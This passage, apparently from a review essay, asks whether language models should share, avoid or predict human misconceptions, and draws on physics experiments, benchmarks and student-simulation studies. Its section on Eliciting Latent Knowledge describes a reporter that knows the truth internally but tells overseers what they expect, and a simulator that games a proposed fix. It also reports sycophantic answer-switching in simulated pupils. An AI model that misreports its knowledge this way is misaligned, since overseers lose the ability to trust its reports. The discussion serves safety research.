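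Supporters of the normative view can therefore no longer argue that larger models will repeat more of people's false beliefs, but they can still argue that training a model to predict text does not favor a true sentence over an equally common false one, so truthfulness has to come from something other than text prediction.

### When a model knows better than it reports

A model would most obviously learn to output the truth in post-training, but post-training often relies on human judgements, which can be wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe how a model trained on such judgements might represent the truth internally and still output people's mistake.

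*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage would still look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

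The developers want access to that knowledge, so they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases too complicated for people to follow.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly. But when the footage misleads people into thinking the diamond is still there, the human simulator reports that it is there, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

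Training on people's answers can't favour the direct translator. Let $s$ be the state of the room as the predictor represents it, and $v$ what a person gets to see. Write $t(s)$ for the translator's answer and $h(v)$ for the person's, which is also the simulator's answer and the label used in training. If the loss $L$ is the share of answers that differ from the label, then

$$L_{\text{translator}} - L_{\text{simulator}} = \Pr\big[\,t(s) \neq h(v)\,\big] - 0.$$

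If the predictor is right about the room, the translator's disadvantage equals the rate at which people mislabel the training cases. With perfect labels, the two reporters tie. If people mislabel 20 cases in 10,000, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,980, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mention the effect of mistakes in passing. They are mainly concerned with the tie, which leaves it uncertain which reporter training will produce even when nobody makes an error.

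The ball problem shows how hard this would be to detect. A human simulator trained by people who expect a curve would answer "curved" and predict that others expect a curve too. The folk model gives the same two answers, but it does not represent the ball's true path, while the simulator is part of a system that does. Asking both to place the cup might tell them apart, since the system with the simulator could put the cup in the right place and still answer "curved".

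On the normative view, matching human errors is a warning sign, because it is good evidence that a model reports what people think and not what its own world model contains. The descriptive view values the same errors as good evidence that the model resembles people. Suppose a tester starts with even odds on whether a reporter is a translator or a simulator. Asking a hundred questions that people answer correctly doesn't change the odds. The tester then asks a question that people get wrong, and the reporter gives the popular wrong answer. If a simulator would always give that answer, and a translator would give it only 5% of the time because of some other fault, the odds are now 20 to 1 in favour of the simulator. Well-known misconceptions suit this test because the tester knows the right answer, while the people who labelled the training data may not have known it.

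Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a reporter that simulates a physicist will also answer "straight" and go wrong only where physicists do, on questions where nobody has the correct answers to check against. Christiano and colleagues also don't show that real training produces human simulators. They look for ways a training method could fail, and don't count it as a solution if they can describe one. Many proposed fixes have faced further counterexamples of this kind. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary more without being any more accurate.

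### Truth and calibration in Claude's constitution

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, trains its models using a document that describes how they should behave, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Askell and colleagues write that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and that its confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. They also want Claude to help people reason for themselves, because it talks to so many people at once that pushing its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They accept that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these aims.

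"Truthful" means something different here than it does in TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues score whether an answer is true, while Askell and colleagues ask for sincerity. If the folk model believes that the ball curves, its answer is sincere but false. The human simulator's answer fails both standards, because it is false and misreports what the system knows. The constitution is stricter about evasive answers, however. TruthfulQA gives "No comment" full marks for truth, while Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

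A model scored against the truth can still describe other people's beliefs. In the constitution's example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. By the same reasoning, it can answer "a curve" when a teacher asks what the class will draw.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure that rewards both calibration and accuracy, is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose again that 40 people in 100 draw a curve. A model that copies this split gives "straight" a probability of 0.6 and scores $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$ on the ball's path. A model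 that gives it 0.95 scores 0.0025. The first model's 0.6 matches how people answer exactly, but it is far too low for the path the ball actually takes.

Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean better calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most correct answers (82.7%), while Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly had the best Brier score with 76.0% correct. But the human tester had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, so models can still have something to learn from people when both are scored against the truth.

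### Where the answer key comes from

The ball problem has a settled answer that anyone can check with a tube and a table. Other answer keys depend on someone's judgement. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false even though it is standard astrology. An outside researcher who checked 100 of their questions disagreed with the key on 7%. They also marked 6% of a human participant's answers as false, and they suspect that the researcher and the participant were mistaken in some of these cases.

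In the online discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one commenter suggested that many of the questions were badly labelled. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it contains mistakes, as nearly all such benchmarks do, but said the commenter had pointed to only one disputed label. The commenter accepted this but objected that 60% of the sources for the true answers were Wikipedia pages. Some answers also go out of date, and Namjoo and colleagues removed four time-sensitive questions from a shortened set of 100.

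Errors of this size hardly mattered when the best model scored 58% and the human 94%, but they matter more for models with scores near 100%. A model loses marks when it is right and the key is wrong. If 6% of the 817 labels (about 49) are open to dispute, a difference between scores of 95% and 98% could come entirely from errors in the key.

Outside factual questions, there may be no correct answer to score against. Someone who takes a certain $45 over a coin toss for $100 has made an error under some theories of choice but not others, and researchers dispute whether many well-known biases are errors. The case for scoring models against the truth is strongest for mechanics, arithmetic and matters of fact. Extending it to all human judgement requires a separate argument for each standard used.

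People also write the answer keys, which brings back the difficulty Christiano and colleagues describe. If those people share a misconception, a model gains marks by repeating it. A medieval scholar who believed in impetus, for example, might well have marked "straight" wrong. This is why it matters that Askell and colleagues tie calibration to evidence rather than official opinion, though someone still has to judge whether a model that departs from official opinion has followed the evidence or made a mistake.

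### What a correct answer leaves out

Suppose the engineer's assistant has already glued the cup down where the ball would go if it kept curving, and asks the model why the ball keeps missing. The model could truthfully answer that the ball travels in a straight line, but an assistant who believes that a curving ball keeps curving may decide that the model has misunderstood the chute. A better reply would explain that only the wall was making the ball curve. To choose that explanation, the model has to work out what the assistant believes.

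A score against the truth gives no credit for knowing about the mistake a model would need to correct, so the informed model scores no better than the correct model. As Lin and colleagues point out, TruthfulQA leaves out conversations, so a model can do well on it without having to change anyone's mind. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, models did far better alone than members of the public did with the models' help. The users got little benefit from what the models knew, which suggests how large the gap can be between what a model knows and how much it helps people. Misconceptions were probably not the main cause in that study.

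## The case for a model that knows human errors without sharing them

A physics teacher knows that the ball leaves the tube in a straight line and that many students will draw a curve. Believing in the curve would not help the teacher understand them better. On the third view, a language model should be like this teacher: it should give the right answer when it answers for itself and accurately predict what other people will say when asked. In the ball problem, only the informed model does both.

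### Two scores for one question

Take any question that has a right answer. Ask a model for the answer, and then ask it what share of people would give each possible answer. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model itself answers $a$, and let $a^*$ be the right answer. Let $f(a)$ be the share of people it expects to answer $a$, and $P(a)$ the share who really do. One simple pair of scores is

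$$T = q(a^*), \qquad F = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |f(a) - P(a)|.$$

The truth score $T$ is how often the model is right. The forecast score $F$ is 1 if the model's forecast matches people's answers exactly, and 0 if the forecast contains only answers that nobody gives.

Suppose again that 40 people in 100 draw a curve. The correct model has no information about the mistake, so it predicts that everyone will draw a straight line, and its forecast score is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. We can also add a *copying model*, which answers "curved" 40% of the time and predicts that 40% of people will do the same.

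| | Own answer | Forecast of people who draw a curve | $T$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | straight | 0% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Folk model | curved | 100% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Copying model | curved 40% of the time | 40% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Informed model | straight | 40% | 1 | 1 |

The two scores have to stay separate because their average doesn't distinguish the correct model from the copying model. Both average 0.8, although the correct model contains no information about the mistake and the copying model repeats it.

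To forecast well, a model also has to know how common the mistake is. If the informed model had read about the curved path and assumed that 80% of people draw it, its forecast score would be 0.6, the same as the correct model's. This could easily happen, because people who write about a misconception say more about those who hold it than about those who don't.

### Good solvers can be poor forecasters

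Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like this one on more than 20 models in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. They used about 4,200 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT, all with data on how hard real test-takers had found them. The models answered the questions. They also estimated how hard students would find each one, this time with the right answers provided. The researchers scored these estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the questions by difficulty in the same order as the students' results do.

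The average correlation was only 0.28. GPT-5 got about 95% of the questions right but had a correlation of just 0.34, while GPT-4.1 got about 90% right and had the best correlation, 0.44. The models tended to underestimate difficulty, and they agreed with one another more than with the students. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models could solve 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students.

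Asking a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge. They gave the models no examples of students' work, and the models might do better with some. A forecast should also include which wrong answer students choose, since difficulty shows only how many go wrong.

### Reading people's wants from their mistakes

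An assistant may need to predict human mistakes even if it never has to imitate anyone, because it has to infer what people want from what they do.

Suppose a robot sees someone put a cup where the ball would arrive if it kept curving. The robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the person wants to catch the ball rather than keep the cup out of its way. It assumes that everyone knows the physics, so someone who wanted to catch the ball would put the cup there only by a slip, say 2% of the time, while someone who wanted to keep the cup clear might do so half the time. The odds become 9 × 0.02 to 0.5, or about a 26% chance that the person wants to catch the ball. The robot may then try to help by moving the cup even further away.

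Now suppose the robot allows for the 40% of people who expect a curve. They would put the cup there 98% of the time if they wanted to catch the ball and 2% of the time if they didn't. Across everyone, the two probabilities are

$$0.4 \times 0.98 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.404 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.308.$$

The odds are then 9 × 0.404 to 0.308, or about 12 to 1, that the person wants to catch the ball. The robot can move the cup to where the ball will really go. This requires the straight path for predicting the ball's motion and the curved path for modeling the person.

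Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a helper of this kind for Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their 12 players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Using landings with known goals, the program estimated the physics that would have made the players' actions sensible, which turned out to be a slower version of the game. It then used this false physics to infer where a player was trying to go, and the real physics to get the spacecraft there.

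With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Twelve players is a small sample, but Reddy and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew exactly what the simulated user wanted and believed. A standard method inferred the wrong goals when it assumed the user knew the real physics, but it recovered the true goals well once it had an estimate of the user's false beliefs.

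People can also be wrong about their own future choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes someone whose behaviour makes little sense whether she prefers a vegetarian cafe or a doughnut shop, but does make sense if she made a plan without foreseeing that she would abandon it.

Human observers make some allowance for bad planning. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), an agent in a simple game locks the gem it wants out of reach because it hasn't planned far enough ahead. People who watched could still tell which gem it wanted. The computer model that best matched their judgements allowed for mistakes in both plans and actions.

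### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show a limit to inferring what people want from how they behave. They describe a person as having two parts. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour and includes every false belief and bias. The person's behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who sees $\pi$ has to work out $R$ without knowing $p$.

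Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. For any planner $p$, they define an opposite planner $-p$, which does for each goal what $p$ would do for the reverse of that goal. Then

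$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

One explanation is that the person with the cup wants to catch the ball and plans sensibly, but expects the ball to curve. Another is that the person wants to miss the ball and always picks the plan that seems worst for missing it. Both predict exactly the same behaviour, and the second is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't decide between them.

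Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must include how strong each bias is and when it applies. They give reasons for this last step but don't prove it.

An observer therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. The robot in the example had a built-in assumption that people who want to catch a ball usually put the cup where they think the ball will go. The Lunar Lander program relied on players pursuing the goals the researchers had set them.

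This matters for the third view because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything the person will do, and so get a perfect forecast score, without knowing what the person wants. In practice, the observer could ask, but the person's reply is also behaviour, so the observer would have to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

A model can also wrongly treat a preference as a mistake. Someone who takes a guaranteed $45 over a coin toss for $100 may just dislike risk, and an assistant that attributed the choice to bias could override what the person wanted.

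### Language models expect people to be rational

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make the robot's first mistake. They asked five models to predict people's choices (the forward task) and to infer people's preferences from their choices (the inverse task).

The forward task used choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem. The researchers used the 9,831 problems in which people could see the odds and received feedback. They asked the models to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble, and to make the choice themselves. Because of the cost, they asked Claude 3 Opus only to predict one person's choice.

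The table below gives the results for the first task when the models reasoned step by step. The middle column shows how closely the predictions followed the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

| | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
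| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o expected people to follow the rule almost always, but they followed it much less closely. GPT-4o's own choices correlated with the rule at 0.93, so it gave nearly the same answers for other people as for itself, as the correct model does in the ball problem.

Answering without step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions less rational but no closer to people's choices. Their correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, and their correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. Without this reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all in some problems.

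The prompts may have pushed the models towards expected value, because they described the person as having "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". An appendix table on the models' sampling settings also gives GPT-4o a correlation of only about 0.54 for what looks like the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The main finding is still likely to be right, because the figures in the other two tasks are high (0.85 for predicted shares and 0.93 for GPT-4o's own choices).

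The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. With step-by-step reasoning, its predictions for monkeys followed the expected-value rule less closely than its predictions for people, and they matched people's actual choices better. So the model could predict less rational choices, but it did not do so for people.

The inverse task came from a psychology experiment in which people looked at 47 choices made by someone else, each between groups of sweets or, in another version, groups of electric shocks. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. Giving up two other sweets, A and B, to get X is much stronger evidence of liking it than taking X when it is the only option.

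The usual model of this inference assumes that people tend to choose what they value more, but with some noise. If $U_j$ is the total value of the items in group $j$, the probability of choosing that group is

$$p(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

Suppose A and B are worth 1 each, so the pair is worth 2. If X is worth 3, a person will choose it over the pair with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^2)$, or about 0.73. If X is worth 1, the probability is about 0.27. Seeing someone choose X therefore multiplies the odds that X is worth 3 rather than 1 by about 2.7.

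The language models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with the human participants' ranking and 0.95 with the noisy rational model's. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the rational model's. For electric shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was further from the rational model's (0.74 at best) but still fairly close to people's (0.87).

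When people interpret what others do, they assume that others are mostly rational, as language models do. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people predicted others' gambles and expected those choices to be closer to risk-neutral than they were. This overconfidence in other people's rationality is a misconception that language models seem to share. A forecast score must therefore compare a model's predictions with what people do. Comparing them with people's predictions of others would reward the model for repeating the mistake.

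Liu and colleagues suggest separating alignment with human expectations from alignment with human behaviour, and training a model for each. Supporters of the third view would prefer one model that can answer both kinds of question. The models in this study are from 2024, but prompting later models for a human's choice has not eliminated the gap either. Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicts those choices far better.

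### Holding a misconception on request

Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models behave less like people. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand people less, since the informed model can predict the mistake about the ball without sharing it. Researchers could test whether real models can do the same by asking them to answer as someone who holds a particular misconception.

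Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven models to play a pupil who has just given a wrong answer in mathematics, and then gave them feedback from a teacher. For the pupil in the earlier example, who swaps the digits in the units column and so works out 52 − 38 as 26, *targeted* feedback would explain why the digits can't be swapped. *Misaligned* feedback would address a misconception that this pupil doesn't have. *Generic* feedback would only tell the pupil that the answer is wrong.

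A pupil who really holds the misconception should change to the right answer mainly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues call this the *selective update criterion*. If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, their *selective flip score* is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G).$$

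A score near 0 means that the content of the feedback makes almost no difference. These are the results for four of the models on one of the two sets of problems:

| | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

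The models seem to have treated any sign of disapproval as a reason to solve the problem properly. Models that were better at solving problems unaided were less selective about which feedback they responded to. Prompting them to consider whether the feedback was relevant barely helped.

The models in Do and colleagues' study had to infer the misconception from the wrong answer, and some may have failed to. But in a further test, the models first had to explain the wrong answer, and several of the stronger ones gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception but still dropped the misconception after the teacher's reply. The criterion is also somewhat idealised, because a real pupil told to "try again" will sometimes find the right method without further help.

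Training raised the scores considerably. The researchers wrote prompts to generate example replies in which a pupil changes to the right answer only after targeted feedback, and otherwise defends the mistake, keeps to it or gets confused. Training on these examples raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, by 0.555 on one set of problems and 0.250 on the other, and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.447 and 0.090. Further training that rewarded selective changes usually added a little more, and much of the improvement carried over to the problem set the models hadn't trained on.

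In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) got much better results without any training. They tested 13 models on 60 questions about what short Python programs would do, with two questions for each of 30 known misconceptions. For example, some beginners think that Python always checks both halves of a condition joined by "and". One program checks that a list has something in it and that its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first half and carries on normally, but a beginner with this misconception expects an error.

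The models first answered the questions normally, then answered them again after a prompt with a description of the misconception and an instruction to hold it.

| | Correct when answering normally | Gave the misconception's answer on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 100% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-coder (30B) | 96.7% | 45.0% |
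| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 83.3% | 38.3% |

Claude Opus 5 made none of these mistakes but could reproduce nearly all of them. When shown a wrong answer, it also picked the right misconception from the list of 30 in 96.7% of cases. Qwen3-coder, which has had extra training on code, would start reasoning with the misconception and then switch to solving the problem, much like the simulated pupils.

Half of Yeltekin and Bauer's questions were true-or-false, so a model could give the expected wrong answer to those by reversing the correct one. The task was also easier than Do and colleagues' because the prompt spelled out the misconception and no teacher challenged the answer. Passing this test doesn't require information about how many beginners hold each misconception, since the expected wrong answers came from definitions of the misconceptions rather than counts of what students wrote.

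In these studies, models can reproduce errors they don't make themselves, at least when someone describes the error first. They are much worse at working out for themselves which questions people will find hard, or how often people will depart from expected value. None of the studies compares a base model with the same model after post-training, so it's unclear whether post-training reduced models' understanding of human errors or whether they never had it.

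### Whether training can keep the two abilities apart

A critic of the third view may object that a model can't learn human errors this thoroughly without starting to make them. Training changes one set of internal connections, which the model uses both for its own answers and for its predictions about people.

There is some evidence for this. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024) trained models on pupils' algebra mistakes and found that as the models got better at reproducing a mistake, they got much worse at solving problems correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied the problem further in three small models. One of the mistakes was to expand $a(bx + c)$ as $abx + c$, which leaves the last term unmultiplied. Models trained on examples of a single mistake also began to fail on types of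 problem where that mistake couldn't arise.

Two changes prevented most of the damage. One was mixing correct solutions into the training examples, and for most mistakes one correct solution for every four wrong ones was enough. The other was teaching more kinds of mistakes. When the models learned ten kinds at once, with 100 to 800 examples of each, they became steadily better at reproducing them, while their accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing many different mistakes helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

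Their second kind of model, which they compare to an expert tutor, is very close to what supporters of the third view want. But it needed a lot of data. With 80 examples per mistake, it learned only one of the ten mistakes to the required 90% accuracy. It also needed every step of the faulty working. Models trained only on the final wrong answers reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, and schools usually keep only the final answers.

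The experiment's data was also tidier than ordinary training data. A computer program generated all the algebra, so the researchers knew which solutions were wrong and why. Most written text doesn't identify the false beliefs it contains.

The third view also faces the difficulty Christiano and colleagues raise. A model with a high forecast score can already predict people's answers, as their human simulator does. If raters share a popular mistake and reward it, the model could learn to give the answer it predicts from people as its own.

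## Whether misconceptions and biases belong to the human world model

A person's answer may depend on how they are tested, though supporters of all three views tend to write as if there were one human answer to compare a model with. Someone who draws a curved path for the ball may still put a hand in the right place to catch it. Their world model may then contain the straight path, and the curve may come from how they approached a question on paper. If so, a language model that answers "straight" could be closer to the human world model than one that answers "curved".

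### The curved-tube experiments

The error became well known through an experiment that McCloskey, Caramazza and Green published in 1980. As The Christian Science Monitor reported, they gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curves and asked how each ball would travel once nothing was bending its path. Fifteen had no formal training in physics, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. For a C-shaped tube, 33% of the students drew a path that kept curving, compared with 51% for a spiral tube and 30% for a ball whirled on a string.

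Some of the students explained in interviews that the tube or the string gives the ball a curving "momentum", which eventually runs out. McCloskey took such explanations as signs that people hold a general theory of motion much like the medieval impetus theory. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, report that McCloskey found this theory in 11 of 13 people interviewed at length. On this account, the curve is part of the human world model because people predict it from a belief about what keeps things moving.

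Cooke and Breedin doubt that the belief is so general. Students applying one theory should give the same answer for the C and the spiral, because the ball leaves both in the same way. Yet the error rate was 18 percentage points higher for the spiral. The same students saw both diagrams, so at least 18% of them must have drawn a curve for the spiral but not for the C.

Cooke and Breedin tested how much such details matter by giving 60 people, most of them students, 12 problems about a tube, a cliff, a pendulum and a rocket. They varied details that make no difference to physics or to the impetus theory. In one version of the tube problem, they turned the picture so that the mouth pointed down the page, although the text explained that the tube lay flat. Half the participants drew the path and the rest picked one of four; half saw the objects move and the rest saw still pictures. People's answers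 and the reasons they gave changed with features like these. Cooke and Breedin conclude that people construct their answers on the spot from cues in the problem and from knowledge that need not be naive.

Evidence from children suggests that an odd diagram does not fully explain why people predict a curved path. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and school-age children did worse. One explanation, which Vicovaro (2023) describes in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, is that older children have learned that things keep moving as they were unless something interferes, and they extend this sensible rule to curved motion. On this account, they make the mistake because they know more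 about motion than the younger children do.

Hubbard (2022) notes that researchers disagree about whether belief in impetus is an implicit theory or a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for making judgements. As a heuristic it is reasonable, since friction stops most rolling balls. A heuristic that people use for prediction still belongs to their world model in the broad sense, but it applies to fewer situations than a theory, and people may use it only when something in the problem brings it to mind.

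### On paper and in action

Jennings and Davies compared drawing a ball's path out of a spiral tube with catching the ball. Of the people who had a printed diagram of the tube, 62.5% drew the wrong path. Those who sat in front of a real tube and chose among six printed paths did even worse, and those who had to catch the ball as it rolled out did best.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people act on the straight path, for two reasons. Different people took part in each condition, so the experiment did not show the same person drawing a curved path and reaching for the straight one. The scoring was also stricter on paper, where any curved line counted as an error, while a catch counted as correct if the hand was within an inch of the true path. A ball that kept moving in a circle as wide as the 44 cm spiral would be only an inch off the straight line after travelling about 10 cm,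 so anyone who reached for it closer to the spiral's mouth than that could have expected a curve and still passed.

Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, avoided the first weakness by giving every task to the same people. They analysed the answers of 32 students, who watched a ball swing on a cord on a computer screen. In the catching task, the program cut the cord and the students moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and the students chose when to cut the cord. The students could not see the ball fall and learned only whether it had landed in the bucket. They did 48 versions of each task, five times each. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

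Once the cord is cut, the ball keeps the velocity it had and gravity pulls it down. If it starts at $(x_0, y_0)$ with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, then after $t$ seconds

$$x = x_0 + v_x t, \qquad y = y_0 + v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2.$$

The researchers checked whether these equations, with some allowance for uncertainty, explained each student's catching and releasing better than four wrong rules did. One wrong rule had the ball drop straight down. Another, based on impetus, had it continue along the pendulum's arc for a while and then drop.

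| | Drew paths roughly in line with physics | Drew other or unclear paths |
|---|---|---|
| Physics best explained their catching and releasing | 5 | 19 |
| A wrong rule explained it better | 2 | 6 |

Of the 32 students, 24 (75%) acted in line with physics, but only 7 (22%) drew in line with it. Nineteen acted correctly but drew incorrectly. How a student caught the ball was also a poor predictor of what that student drew, with an average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.52 when the researchers predicted some of a student's catches from the others.

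The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites an earlier version of this work for the claim that people's mistakes largely disappear when researchers present and assess scenes in a dynamic, realistic way. Smith and colleagues' second experiment shows that presentation alone isn't enough. They asked 67 other students to draw the ball's path with a mouse. About half had just seen the pendulum swing, and the rest saw only a still picture. Seeing the motion didn't make the drawings more accurate for any of the four positions. At the top of the swing, where the ball stops for an instant and then drops straight down, 24% of the students who saw the still picture drew the path correctly, compared with only 6% of those who saw the motion. The students who saw the motion apparently did worse because they thought the ball was still moving sideways.

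The task therefore seems to matter more than how realistic the scene is. Smith and colleagues suggest that people simulate the motion when catching a ball because they need a precise prediction, while a request to "draw the path" seems to call only for a general direction, which a simple verbal rule can supply. They think it less likely that people use one accurate system for both tasks and get a noisier answer from it when they draw, because people make the same mistakes when they describe the motion in words without drawing.

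The same person can thus give two human answers, and the researcher's choice of task determines which one a model has to match. A language model's task is more like the drawing. People write down their explanations, but hardly anyone writes down how they moved a hand to catch a ball. If Liu, Gong and colleagues are right that a model gets the human world model from text, it probably gets mostly the part that people can put into words, which on this evidence is the less accurate part. Researchers can fairly compare a chatbot's written answer about the ball with people's, but a disagreement doesn't show that the chatbot has a less human picture of how balls move.

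The pendulum drawings also varied widely. No single pattern accounted for more than 22% of the students, and nobody drew the path that the impetus theory predicts, so there was no common mistake for a model to share. On the spiral tube problem, by contrast, about half of McCloskey's students made the same kind of error.

### Mistakes that survive real objects

Vicovaro reviews many misconceptions that appear in people's actions as well as in their answers on paper. In one experiment, about half of the people predicted that a ball released by a moving carrier would fall straight down, although it keeps its forward motion and lands further on. When the researchers asked people to walk while holding a ball and drop it on a target, about half let go directly above the target and missed. In another experiment, a quarter of the participants pushed a puck through a curved channel as if this would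 make it keep curving on its own.

Many people expect that if they walk parallel to a wall with a mirror on it, they will see their reflection before they are level with the mirror. This error was larger with real mirrors than on paper.

Sometimes the two kinds of evidence conflict for a single belief. People expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one, even when they can hold the objects first, and they judge simulated falls natural when the heavy ball drops impossibly fast. But when they had to catch falling balls, they closed their hands at the right moment whatever the ball weighed. (Air resistance does make heavier objects fall slightly faster, so the belief isn't wholly false, only greatly exaggerated.)

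Vicovaro considers the idea that accurate physics guides people's actions promising but short of evidence. Few studies have looked at people handling real objects, and some of those found the same errors in action as in judgement. Researchers have to determine separately for each misconception whether people use it to predict the world. The belief about dropped balls seems to guide action. The belief about weight affects how falling objects look to people as well as what they say, but it apparently doesn't guide catching.

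### Regular errors without false beliefs

The students who moved the bucket as physics predicts still made consistent errors. They tended to put it too close to the centre of the screen, and when they cut the cord themselves, the ball usually overshot. These errors may not be misconceptions, even though they look like them.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people have an *intuitive physics engine*, which works like the software that moves objects in a video game. The mind builds a rough copy of the scene and runs it forward several times, varying its guesses slightly about what it can't see clearly. The spread of outcomes gives the prediction. In this theory, people use roughly the right physical laws but are uncertain about the details of the scene.

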